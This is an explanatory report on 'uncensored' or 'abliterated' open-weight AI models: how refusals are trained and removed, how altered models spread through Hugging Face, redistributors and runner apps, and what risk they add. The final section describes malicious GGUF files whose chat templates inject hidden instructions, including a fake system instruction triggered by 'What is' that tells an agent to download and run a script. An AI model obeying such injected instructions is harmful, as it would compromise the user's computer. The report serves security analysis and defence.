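# Unrestricted AI models on home computers: how they are distributed, who uses them, and how much risk they add

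## What is an unrestricted local model, and what does it take to run one?

An unrestricted local model is an AI model that runs on its user's own computer and has been altered so that it rarely or never refuses a request. Some of these models write text, as chatbots do, and others make images. The people who produce them usually call them "uncensored" or "abliterated" and give them away on public websites, mainly Hugging Face. By May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models labeled "abliterated" alone, according to Huo Jingnan of NPR (2026), in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. A downloaded copy works without an account or an internet connection, and no company can see what its user asks. Researchers and legislators disagree about how much danger these models add when search engines and ordinary chatbots already exist. They disagree partly over practical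 matters, such as how large a model an ordinary computer can hold and how often an altered model actually answers.

### Weights and refusals

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with a little code that applies them to whatever the user types. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), commissioned by the British government and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a scale of access to models. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, the public can use it through an app or a programming interface while the company keeps the weights, as with Anthropic's Claude. At the open end, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run, change and copy them. These open-weight models include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. People often call them "open source", but the term is loose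 because most of their developers keep the training code and data private, and some attach restrictive licences.

The first and longest stage of training produces a model that continues text on any subject and refuses nothing. The developer adds refusal later by training the model further on human judgements about which answers are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses those judgements to train a second model that scores answers, then uses the scores to train the first model. In direct preference optimization, the developer trains the model directly on the judgements, without a scoring model. Both methods change the model's weights. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can also put filters and monitoring around it, but a downloaded model does not include them.

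The tendency to refuse is therefore stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned, and anyone who has those numbers can change them to remove it while keeping the model's knowledge.

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested ways to delete dangerous knowledge from public models, so that a model without refusals would have little to give away. It used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous skills. No method it tested met all three of its goals, which were to work on a finished model, survive later tampering and leave useful related skills intact. Leaving the material out of the training data looks more promising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which filtering out text on biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning those skills afterwards than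 defences added late in training did.

Neither approach helps with models that have already been published, because nobody can recall their weights. A hub such as Hugging Face can take a listing down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier for many casual users, but a determined user can look for a copy on another site or from someone who saved one. If an open-weight model has a flaw, its developer can only publish a new version and hope that people switch to it, whereas the developer of a closed model can fix the flaw for every user at once.

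### Four things it is not

Several other things also produce answers that a mainstream chatbot would decline to give, and news coverage tends to run them together.

Unrestricted local models are most often confused with jailbroken chatbots. A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, without changing the model's weights. Huo mentions harmful requests posed as poems. A jailbreak may fail the next time, and the provider of a hosted chatbot can watch for it and patch it. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the largest published survey of modified text models up to that point, Sokhansanj (2025) distinguishes unrestricted models by the fact that they answer plain requests and no provider can patch them.

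A permissive system prompt is weaker still. The system prompt is the standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation. Anyone who runs a model at home can write their own, for instance telling the model that it is a novelist's assistant with no taboos. This changes the tone of its responses and may get it to answer some borderline requests. But the refusal training remains in the weights, so the model can still refuse blatant requests.

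A base model, the product of the first training stage, has no refusal training to remove. Some developers publish it alongside the finished chatbot. It hasn't been trained to be helpful either, and may respond to a question with a list of similar questions because that is one plausible way for the text to continue. A patient user can get useful material out of it, but it makes a poor assistant, which is presumably why producers of unrestricted models mostly start from the finished chatbot.

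Hosted "uncensored" chat services are the hardest to distinguish from unrestricted local models, because the model behind one may be exactly the file that other people run at home. The difference is where the model runs. The operator of a hosted service can read conversations, keep logs, close accounts and comply with a court order, none of which is possible with a copy on a private laptop. Large resellers of AI models seem rarely to offer uncensored ones. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many providers. That is a single marketplace, though, and websites that sell uncensored chat directly to consumers don't need to list there.

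### Image generators came first

Image generators can also be unrestricted, although "refusal" fits them less well because the model itself does not decline requests. Instead, its developer leaves certain pictures out of the training data or adds a separate filter that checks each finished image. An unrestricted image model is one that other people have altered or trained further to produce the images its developer tried to prevent.

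Image models reached home computers before chatbots did because they are smaller. Sokhansanj leaves them out of the survey because they tend to have far fewer weights than text models, which makes running and altering them at home much more typical. Stable Diffusion, which the company Stability AI released in August 2022, has about one billion weights and ran on graphics cards that many gamers already owned. Text models followed in March 2023, when the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that could run one of Meta's Llama models on an ordinary processor.

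### The memory arithmetic

Which models a home computer can run depends mostly on its memory, because it has to hold all of a model's weights there to answer at a comfortable speed. Developers usually publish each weight as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, so a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 GB. That is close to the most common size among the modified text models in Sokhansanj's survey. At four bits (half a byte) per weight, the same model takes 4 GB.

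This rounding is called quantization. Sixteen bits can represent about 65,000 different values, but four bits can represent only sixteen. To keep the rounding errors small, the conversion program groups the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. The scales take up space, and the program usually keeps some of the more sensitive weights at higher precision. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists a popular "4-bit" setting that actually averages 4.9 bits per weight and produces a 4.9 GB file. Quantized models lose some accuracy, though Sokhansanj judges that they are still good enough for most practical purposes. They also run faster. In llama.cpp's own timings, the 16-bit version produces 29 tokens (word fragments) a second and the 4-bit version produces 72.

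Running the model also takes working memory beyond the weights, mostly for a record of the conversation so far. For this Llama model, the record takes about 1 GB for every 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. A normal conversation therefore requires 6 or 7 GB in total, including the weights.

The quantized model usually comes as a single file in GGUF, a format the llama.cpp project introduced in August 2023. The file holds the weights and everything else a program needs to use them, such as the model's vocabulary. A runner, such as Ollama or LM Studio, is a desktop program that downloads the file, loads it into memory and passes the user's questions to the model. If the graphics card's memory is too small for the whole file, most runners can put the rest in the computer's ordinary memory, but the answers then come more slowly.

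The sizes below are for the three Llama 3.1 models. The 4-bit figures come from llama.cpp, and the 16-bit figures are half the 32-bit sizes it lists.

| Weights | At 16 bits | At about 4 bits | What can hold the 4-bit file |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | --- |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4.9 GB | a graphics card with 8 GB, or a laptop with 16 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 43.1 GB | a desktop or Mac with 64 GB |
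| 405 billion | 813 GB | 249.1 GB | almost nothing that people keep at home |

The best regular count of people who own the machines in the first row comes from Valve's monthly hardware survey of users of Steam, its online games shop. Tom's Hardware's *16GB GPUs and 8-core CPUs officially become the most popular configs* (2026) reported that in July 2026, 25.9% of users had 16 GB of graphics memory and 25.3% had 8 GB. The 16 GB figure is probably too high. HotHardware (2026) pointed out that the most popular individual cards are cheaper ones with less memory, and guessed that Valve's count includes many machines whose graphics chip borrows from ordinary memory. The November figures don't settle the question, because they swung so wildly that Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, suspected a sampling error or a change in how Valve detects graphics memory. This uncertainty matters less here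 because 8 GB on a graphics card is enough for an 8-billion-weight model at four bits, and a chip that borrows ordinary memory can run one too, but more slowly. However, gamers own better hardware than the average household.

Running a model is harder on cheap new laptops. HotHardware noted in June 2026 that Apple's MacBook Neo and Dell's XPS 13 both sell with 8 GB of memory, which the model has to share with the operating system and the browser. A 4.9 GB file barely fits, so a model with 3 or 4 billion weights, at around 2 GB, is more realistic. Memory is also unlikely to become cheap soon, as the market research firm IDC (2026) does not expect the current shortage to ease before the end of 2027. If home users get more capable models over the next year, it will probably be because small models improve, not because people buy computers with more memory.

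At the upper end, a graphics card with 16 GB can run a 14-billion-weight model at four bits per weight (about 9 GB), and one with 24 GB can run a 32-billion-weight model (about 20 GB). Models with more than 70 billion weights are mostly too large for home computers. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights and needs about 335 GB even at exactly four bits each, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion and needs 500 GB. Enthusiasts can get around this limit with R1 because it uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, so part of the model can sit in slower memory. Sokhansanj cites groups that have run heavily quantized versions on high-end consumer machines, but a family laptop falls far short of what this requires.

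The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models less than one year behind the best closed models, a figure that often comes up in arguments about open-weight models. But most of the best open-weight models are too large for a normal home computer. The models that do run on one are considerably smaller and weaker, so the gap for most local users is wider than a year.

### How often they answer

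Producers apply the label "uncensored" to their own models, so it could be mere advertising. To test it, Sokhansanj picked 20 text models from a range of families, drawn from 8,608 Hugging Face repositories whose names or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened the model's safeguards, and added five unmodified models as controls. Each model received 50 requests that a well-behaved chatbot should decline. A response counted as compliance if it gave at least part of what was requested, while refusals, error messages and gibberish counted as non-compliance.

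The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the controls with 19.2%. One control, a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, raised the controls' average by complying with 39%, while the other four averaged about 14%. Compliance with outright harmful instructions, such as a request for a phishing scam script, rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. Only 2.6% of the modified models' answers were gibberish, so the alteration had not broken the models. Size made little difference. A model with 14 billion weights ranked sixth of the 20, ahead of many larger ones, and the second-ranked model was a version quantized to five bits.

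So the label is broadly accurate, though 80% falls short of "never refuses". The best of the 20 models answered nearly everything, while others still declined a fair share of requests and were least likely to answer those for racist or sexist material.

There are reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. The author alone settled the list of requests, editing a first draft written by an AI model. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its grades matched a human's on 99.7% of a sample of 300, but that human was also the author. The requests also vary widely. A few ask for something physically dangerous, but more than a dozen test Chinese content rules, including one that asks for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. An average across such a list measures how willing a model is to answer, not how dangerous it is, and the grading did not test whether a set of instructions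 would work.

Another problem is that the 20 models tested did not include the 8-billion-weight models that dominate the survey and that an ordinary computer can hold. The selection favoured the larger members of each family, so the smallest modified model had 14 billion weights, and all the models ran on a data-centre chip with 96 GB of memory. The finding that size hardly matters therefore covers only the range from 14 to 70 billion weights. The 8-billion-weight models may well comply just as readily, since refusing takes no great ability, but size probably does affect the quality of their answers.

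## How does a modified model get from its maker to thousands of copies?

An unrestricted text model usually reaches home computers in four steps. A laboratory such as Meta or Alibaba trains a model and publishes the weights. A producer downloads them, removes the refusals and uploads the result to Hugging Face under a new name. Redistributors convert that upload into smaller files that fit on home computers and post them under their own accounts. Runners and other applications then fetch the smaller files for their users. Many laboratories release their models under licences that let anyone modify and republish them without asking permission. Removing the refusals can also be cheap. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that in 2024 removed most of the refusals from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200.

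### One model's route

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, follows one model along this route. The French laboratory Mistral AI published Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion weights. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, then commissioned the creator of Dolphin, a long-running family of unrestricted models, to make a version that would rarely refuse requests. The altered weights went up on Hugging Face, where hobbyists made 73 compressed copies of them. Programmers also published 77 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use either this model or Venice's paid service.

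The hobbyists' versions made the model practical to run at home because 4-bit compression shrinks it from 48 GB to about 15 GB. Venice charges 20 cents per million input tokens for the hosted model it calls Venice Uncensored, while the copies on Hugging Face are free to download.

The reseller OpenRouter added the commissioned model in July 2025 and advertised its refusal rate as 2.2%, compared with 71% for Claude and 64% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini (OpenRouter, 2025). These figures depend heavily on the test, and Claude's rate is so high that most of the requests must have been chosen to provoke a refusal. The single uncensored model that Sokhansanj found on OpenRouter three months later may well have been the same one.

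Most unrestricted models have no company behind them, and most have far fewer than 73 copies. But the same accounts redistribute models with and without company backing. The two accounts that have made the most copies of unrestricted models overall also copied Venice's model.

### Counting originals and copies

To see how common this route is, 10a Labs looked for unrestricted models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It searched for 55 telltale terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and checked everything published by 15 prolific producers. This turned up 17,727 candidate repositories (a repository is the page and set of files under which an account publishes a model). OpenAI's GPT-5 classed 3,471 of them as originals, meaning that the account had made the alterations, and 8,164 as compressed copies of already altered models. Another 547 were blends of several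 models, and 178 were datasets connected with removing safeguards. The remaining 30% were false alarms.

No human checked the sorting, so its error rate is unknown. Confusing originals with copies would matter most, because the study's main figure, an average of 2.4 copies per original, is the number of copies divided by the number of originals. The search would also have missed producers who avoid the usual words, and it did not cover other sites, such as ModelScope, a Chinese model hub. The number of repositories can also differ from the number of models, because two repositories can hold the same weights and one can hold the same model at several sizes.

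Still, the total is similar to other estimates. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories six months earlier, although that search included the word "roleplay" and so probably caught some models that nobody had altered to stop them refusing. Lin and colleagues, cited by 10a Labs, used a different method and identified about 11,000 models in 2025. A total of about ten thousand repositories by early 2026 therefore seems reasonable, which is less than half a percent of the hub. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, put the hub's size at more than 3 million models and 18 million users in September, when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.9 billion.

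### Producers and the effect of automation

Production of originals looks scattered. At least 1,055 accounts made at least one during the period, and 61% of them published only one. The 22 busiest accounts made 31% of the originals, though the study may overstate the share of the busiest producers, because it went through the whole output of 15 of them and found most other people's models only by keyword.

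Until late 2025, altering a model took some knowledge of its internals. Then the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free program that automates the work. He objects to the idea that this makes a model malicious, and told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine" (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026).

10a Labs found no originals made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's output. Producers published about 89 originals a month over the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055 in the final count.

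Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026. If that share held for the whole period after its release, producers were still making about 155 originals a month by other or unknown means, well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those may be unlabelled Heretic models, since 10a Labs could not tie 38% of all originals to a specific technique or tool. The earlier average also goes back to the start of 2024, when monthly output was lower, according to Sokhansanj's counts, so the rate just before Heretic appeared was likely higher than 89 and the increase smaller than the difference between the two averages.

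Heretic seems to have changed how people take part. About 49% of the accounts that used it published a single model, compared with 69–75% of those that retrained models. Heretic's users averaged 4.6 models each. One account altered models from 72 different families in 79 days, which would be hard to do by hand. It is less clear how much this widens the choice for someone looking for a model to run. Many of the new originals may be near-duplicates, because many producers can alter the same popular model, and the study did not check for this.

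### Where the original weights come from

Producers can only alter models that laboratories publish, and they now start from Chinese models about as often as Western ones. In the first quarter of 2024, Chinese families made up 1% of the new repositories whose origin 10a Labs could identify. Their share had reached 55% by the second quarter of 2025 and has since moved between 43% and 51%. Over the whole period, Western families still account for more of the modified models, 57% against 38%, because Meta's Llama had an early lead.

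These quarterly figures include copies as well as originals. A redistributor that converts a large batch of Chinese models in one quarter will raise that quarter's Chinese share, even if producers' choices haven't changed.

Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 80% of the Chinese entries. 10a Labs thinks that producers use Qwen mainly because it is widely available and popular, and that they have no particular preference for Chinese models. Its evidence is that the leading producers choose very different base models. An account called huihui-ai takes 61% of its base models from Chinese families, while two other top producers take 83% and 69% of theirs from Western ones. The largest redistributors copy both without distinction.

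Three producers are a small sample, but Sokhansanj's data support the same conclusion. Qwen's share of modified models rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% after it. The share of Gemma, Google's American model family, rose from 4.2% to 11.9% over the same period, so the shift was not only toward Chinese models. Sokhansanj attributes Qwen's growth partly to its good documentation and support for many languages, and Gemma's to the range of sizes Google offers. The unmodified Qwen models in the compliance test also refused most requests, which is evidence against the idea that producers choose Qwen because its refusals are weak.

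Availability and preference are hard to separate completely, though. People who choose Qwen because it is good, well documented and the right size do have a preference, but it isn't about refusals. A firmer test would compare the Chinese share of unrestricted models with the Chinese share of all modified models on Hugging Face. If the two were about the same, the share among unrestricted models would need no special explanation.

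Producers also favour sizes that suit home computers. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights make up 41% of all entries 10a Labs found.

### Who makes the copies

Far fewer people do most of the copying. 10a Labs counted at least 1,011 redistributors, about as many as there were producers, but three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies. The largest, mradermacher, made 2,905 of them, or 36%. Triangle104 made 936, and a student developer made 364. The student claims to belong to mradermacher's team. If that is true, the team made 40% of the copies.

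Producers and redistributors are mostly different people. Only 24% of producers also redistribute, and 10a Labs saw no sign of explicit coordination between the two groups. They don't need to coordinate, because redistributors can download the public originals from Hugging Face. Some redistributors also convert models on request. Mradermacher, for example, runs a partly automated conversion process with a public request system, where users have opened around 3,000 discussions. Users can ask for a version of a model in a format that their computer can run. Other groups serve particular machines, such as a community of about 4,000 members that converts models for Apple's chips.

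People make more copies of the originals that are in demand. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of huihui-ai's 192 originals, an average of more than nine each, compared with slightly under two for everyone else's originals.

It is hard to tell how deliberately the redistributors choose unrestricted models. 10a Labs reports that such models make up 80% of mradermacher's output and 6% of the student's. But it also credits the student with more than 26,000 models, and 364 unrestricted models out of 26,000 is only 1.4%. The percentages probably don't cover each account's whole output, so mradermacher may also be converting many ordinary models that the search missed.

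Sokhansanj measured concentration by downloads and found it was even higher. By 9 September 2025, the 8,608 repositories in that survey had drawn 43.1 million tracked downloads. Of the 1,303 accounts, the top 20 had served 85.8% of those downloads and the top five had served 60.6%. (The paper's abstract attributes the 60.6% to the top 5% of accounts, but the figures in the text are for five accounts.) Mradermacher came first here too, with 18.5% of the repositories and 21.5% of the downloads.

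The two studies measure slightly different things. Sokhansanj ranks all accounts together, whether they alter models or only repackage them, and the same computer can download a model many times, so downloads are not a count of users. But both studies find that a small number of accounts supply most of what circulates. Sokhansanj suggests that users tend to choose accounts with an established reputation. That seems plausible, since someone choosing between a dozen versions of the same model has little other information to judge them by.

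In Sokhansanj's comparison of file types, compressed models made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads, which appears to contradict the idea that home users rely on compressed copies. Sokhansanj concludes that most people use small models uncompressed, and that the compressed versions largely go unused.

The 10.1% share for compressed models is hard to reconcile with mradermacher's 21.5% of all downloads. 10a Labs counts the account as a maker of compressed copies, and all seven of its models in Sokhansanj's compliance test were compressed, so it alone should have pushed the compressed share well past 10.1%. The figure is probably low because Sokhansanj left out a third of the repositories, whose labels were missing or ambiguous. A repository that offers one model at several levels of compression could easily fall into that group. The comparison also treated models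 without a compression label as full-size. The true share of compressed downloads is probably much higher than 10.1%, but neither study gives a figure to replace it.

### When an original disappears

A compressed copy is a complete file in a separate repository under another person's account, so it stays available if the producer or Hugging Face removes the original. Ollama keeps its own registry, so a copy there can outlast every copy on Hugging Face. Copies can also be easier to get than the original. Sokhansanj points out that some laboratories require users to log in before downloading a model, but a third party who reposts the files does not have to require a login.

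Even a large company can lose control of its own model once people have downloaded it. In April 2024 Microsoft released a model called WizardLM 2 and withdrew it a few hours later because the company had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. In 2026, after one of Microsoft's image models disappeared from Hugging Face, a user posted an archived copy under the heading *Mage-Flow*, noting that the original MIT licence permits redistribution. Neither was an unrestricted model when Microsoft released it, but people can copy and repost unrestricted models in the same way.

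Triangle104, a big redistributor, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models after 10a Labs had collected the data for its study. The account's 936 copies made up 11% of all the compressed copies in the study, which does not report who removed them or why. The study states that they "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem", but gives no count of those found elsewhere. The files that remain are those other people saved or reposted, along with the versions that other redistributors had made from the same originals.

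For popular models that is probably enough. Mradermacher and others had also copied the Venice model, so a user who wanted it could easily have found another copy. A model that only Triangle104 had converted might be much harder to find in a form that runs at home. 10a Labs shows convincingly that removing one original model achieves little. It has less evidence about what happens when a redistributor disappears, although it calls redistribution the narrowest point in the chain.

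The work of compressing models has passed from one account to another before. An account called TheBloke made many of the early compressed versions of both ordinary and altered models, but it had become much less active by the time of Sokhansanj's survey. Mradermacher has been active since January 2024, and the supply of compressed models kept growing.

Removing the full-size original makes an altered model harder to improve if nobody has kept an exact copy, though people can go on using the compressed versions. Producers often build on one another's work by training an altered model further or blending it with others, and Sokhansanj notes that these operations work much less well on compressed files.

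Some applications also link to a model file without storing a copy, so deleting the file can cut off their users even when the model remains available elsewhere. In 2026 the publisher of the Ornith model deleted its 4-bit version from Hugging Face, and Olares Market, an app catalogue that linked to that file, had to withdraw the model temporarily. In the forum thread *Model Consoles*, a member of the Olares team called this "a pretty unexpected and rare situation" and logged a request for protection against it.

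A few enthusiasts are now preparing for larger removals. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI programmers, describes a members-only archive, also called LibreAGI, that keeps open-weight models on its members' own computers. Members share the models over BitTorrent, a system in which users send files directly to one another, and earn extra credit for sharing a model of which the archive has only one copy. On 30 November 2026 the archive's public list held 33 items, about 936 GB in all. Of these, 23 were models with their refusals removed, and 30 came from the Qwen family. The files matched the Hugging Face versions exactly. All 30 source repositories were still on Hugging Face the next day, open to anyone, so the archive has not yet had to replace anything.

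## What do runner apps and bundled installers do for someone who cannot code?

Runner apps load a model file so that a person can chat with the model, and a newcomer can now use many of them with only menus and buttons. The apps differ mainly in who picks the models a newcomer sees first and how easily the newcomer can get all the others.

### Who picks the models

LM Studio leaves the choice of model almost entirely to the user. According to LM Studio's *Download an LLM*, the built-in downloader can fetch any supported model from Hugging Face, and users can search by keyword, type an account name or paste in a web address. The company's staff also choose "Staff Picks", which often include Alibaba's models, according to Qwen's *LM Studio*. But the search covers all of Hugging Face, so users can find an unrestricted model even if the company doesn't list or recommend it.

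*Download Offline Models*, from another runner called Msty, points most people to a hand-picked list of models and offers "more advanced users" a page that searches both Hugging Face and Ollama's registry.

Ollama's registry, the company's own collection of models, has included unrestricted ones almost from the start. *Run Llama 2 uncensored locally* (2023), which the company published a few weeks after its program's first release, promoted three of them. The post compared Meta's Llama 2 with an uncensored version on a handful of mostly harmless questions. Llama 2 refused a question about who made Rose promise never to let go in *Titanic* and a request for a recipe for "dangerously spicy mayo". The uncensored version answered both. It also answered a question about how Tylenol is made, but wrongly listed aspirin and caffeine among the ingredients. The post ended with a short disclaimer: "Uncensored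 models carry their own risk. Please use them accordingly."

Users can also load models from Hugging Face into Ollama. This was possible by October 2024, when Spring (2024), a toolkit for Java programmers, published instructions for it and Hugging Face put the number of compatible models at 45,000. The process is less convenient than in LM Studio. In April 2026, cowley.tech's *Running Hugging Face models on Ollama* (2026) described a button on the model's page that displays a command for the user to run. The same button opens the model in the program itself for LM Studio users, according to Hugging Face's *GGUF usage with LM Studio*.

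Other programs bundle more of the work, or less of it, into one download.

| Program | What the download contains | Who chooses the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ollama | a runner with a chat window | the user, from Ollama's registry, or from Hugging Face with a command |
| LM Studio, Jan, GPT4All | a runner with a chat window | the user, from a short list or a search of Hugging Face |
| KoboldCpp | a runner in a single program file | the user, who supplies a GGUF file |
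| llamafile | a runner and usually a model, in one file | whoever made the file |
| Pinokio | a launcher for other people's installation scripts | often the author of the script |
| Stability Matrix | a launcher for image generators | the user, from a built-in browser for model hubs |

With llamafile and many Pinokio scripts, the newcomer may never choose a model. This is convenient, but it lets a stranger decide whether the model refuses any requests.

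Some small applications built on top of the runners also choose an unrestricted model for the user. 10a Labs searched GitHub for projects that use, recommend or default to an unrestricted model and found 1,643. They include 92 programs for erotic roleplay and storytelling, some of which instruct the user to pick an "uncensored" model through Ollama during installation. Few people seem to have noticed these 76 roleplay and 16 storytelling projects, which average 3.7 stars each (a star is GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark or a like).

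Another 110 of the 1,643 projects mention Telegram, a messaging app where a programmer can connect a model to a chatbot account. Someone who cannot code can then use the model by messaging the bot, without installing anything. But whoever runs the bot can read the conversation, as with any hosted service.

### A newcomer's path

Someone with an ordinary laptop and no programming experience could use LM Studio. Its beginner's guide has them install the program, open a tab called Discover, and pick a suggested model or search for another. They then choose between versions of the model that are compressed by different amounts. The versions have cryptic labels, such as "Q3_K_S", but the instructions mainly advise taking a 4-bit version or higher if the computer can handle it. After the download, they can start typing.

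The user has to choose a program, a model and a version. The download instructions include no warning about unrestricted models and no step for creating an account, giving an age or confirming anything. Someone who wants an unrestricted model follows the same steps, but types a word into the search box instead of clicking on a suggestion. They then have the added difficulty of choosing among many similar entries from accounts they have never heard of.

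Running an uncensored model also took few steps in 2023. In *Ollama*, Willison (2023) described an installer for Macs with Apple's own chips and a model that downloaded without an account or a waiting list. Two weeks later, Ollama's post on uncensored models gave the exact command to type for each of the three models it promoted. Readers had to choose only the program and the model, and they saw one more warning than LM Studio users do today.

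So the number of decisions has not fallen. The main change is that the user no longer needs the right Mac or a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. On 30 July 2025, Ollama (2025) released an app for Mac and Windows with a chat window, and Birchler (2025) noted in *Ollama's New App* that users can download a selection of models inside it. The programmer Willison (2025) wrote in *Ollama's new app* that Ollama had until then been fine for people comfortable with a terminal but "not much use for everyone else". GPT4All already had an installer and a chat window in 2023, so people who could not use a terminal had an alternative to Ollama.

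At least one recent account from outside the hobbyist community covers the whole process, from installation to use. In *Test d'une IA non censurée*, Colin Golberg (2026), deputy editor of the French consumer technology site Clubic, describes installing a local model advertised as uncensored and asking it for things he would never need in his work. He reports that it answered with disconcerting ease, sometimes after a token refusal. As a technology journalist, however, he is not a typical beginner.

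The programs are also starting to do more than chat. In July 2026 LM Studio (2026) introduced Bionic, an agent that writes code and works on the user's documents and files. According to LM Studio's *Download Local Models*, Bionic shows which models suit the user's device, which should make it easier to choose a version. Bionic can also send work to larger open models on the company's servers. The company promises not to retain the data, but a newcomer who switches to one of those models loses the privacy of a local one.

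### Does ease of installation drive use?

10a Labs argues from the 1,643 GitHub projects that people build on unrestricted models when the models are easy to install, and that the number of models available matters less. If so, the runners and their catalogues influence use more than the producers do.

Programmers created about 30 such projects a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase sped up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic automated the removal of refusals and the supply of new models jumped, so Heretic cannot have started the acceleration. 10a Labs attributes it to the growth of Ollama's distribution system.

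The introductory files of 43% of the projects mention Ollama, and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Dolphin, a family of unrestricted models, powers 499 projects, or 30%. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Dolphin's place in Ollama's registry, which lets a programmer add it to a project with a single command.

The Dolphin figure is the most persuasive of these. Programmers had thousands of unrestricted models to choose from, and almost a third of the projects used one family that was easy to get. But Dolphin is one of the oldest and best-known families, and its creator has published 1,566 repositories on Hugging Face, so it may be popular for reasons other than convenience.

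Only 109 of the 1,643 projects use models by the producer huihui-ai, but those projects have 4,264 stars, about 37% of the total. The projects that attract the most attention may use different models from the many that get little.

The comparison between 43% and 14% is weaker than it looks. At least 43% of the projects mention neither Ollama nor a direct download, so the source of their models is unclear. Projects that mention Ollama may also be using models from Hugging Face, since Ollama can fetch those. Ollama is also popular among people who build on local models generally, and 10a Labs does not compare how often unrestricted and ordinary local AI projects mention it. If the rates are the same, the 43% figure for Ollama is not specific to unrestricted projects.

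It is also hard to say which change at Ollama could have caused the growth. The registry dates from 2023 and the link to Hugging Face from 2024 at the latest. The chat window arrived in mid-2025, but application developers don't need one because their code calls Ollama directly.

AI coding tools also improved a great deal during 2025, so people could produce small software projects of every kind much faster, and laboratories released better small models at about the same time. Either could have produced the same growth even if the models had become no easier to install. Separating these explanations would require comparing the growth in unrestricted projects with the growth in all local AI projects on GitHub over the same months, and the study has no such baseline.

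Even if 10a Labs is right about programmers, we can learn little from its data about people who cannot code. The existence of a GitHub project doesn't show that anyone besides its developer installed it, and with an average of about seven stars per project, many probably had no other users. Ease of installation surely matters to beginners, since someone who cannot use a terminal cannot use a program that requires one. Download figures for unrestricted models in Ollama's registry, from before and after the chat window appeared, would be better evidence of how much it matters than anything on GitHub.

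The hundreds of unrestricted models that producers have added each month since mid-2025 have probably made little difference to newcomers, because there were already far more than anyone could try.

### Malware inside model files

The search box that makes unrestricted models easy to find also exposes newcomers to files from strangers. In November 2026, a researcher at the security project Malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, of which 226,310 contained GGUF files. Five of those carried an attack, and all five advertised "uncensored" or "abliterated" models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) attributes them to two attackers and counts 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The title counts each download as a victim, but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that the number of people may be lower.

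Both attackers used the chat template, a small program inside the GGUF file that assembles the conversation into the text the model reads. Most runners prevent the template from running code on the computer, but it can still add instructions to the conversation, and the user never sees them in the chat window.

The first attacker, an account called Mir2k, hid a Windows trojan after the end of the model's weights. Runners don't read that part of the file, so the model worked normally. The template made the model begin each answer with a line of PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. Windows extracted the trojan from the model file and started it only when the user copied that line and ran it.

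According to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026), on the German site KIberblick, Mir2k uploaded the two files with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced those with the malicious ones on 26 November. People who downloaded the files before the 26th therefore have the trojan on their computers without the trigger.

The trojan can steal passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, except those protected by Chrome's newer encryption, and it targets two cryptocurrency wallets. It can also record keystrokes, the screen and the webcam. It mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle, and Windows crashes if the user tries to stop the trojan.

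The second attacker, timdedid, targeted people who use agents. When the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack works only if the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is not publicly known.

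Security researchers already knew of the attack's components. Researchers hid malware in a model's weights as early as 2021, and the company Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025. Düzgün found no earlier report of an attacker combining a trojan at the end of a model file with a template activated days later.

Cornelißen notes that no one has established how many computers the attackers infected, if any. The number of downloads is tiny compared with the 43.1 million that Sokhansanj counted for modified models by September 2025, and five repositories out of 226,310 is about one in 45,000. But the scan could find only the kinds of tampering it looked for, and only in repositories that were still public that day.

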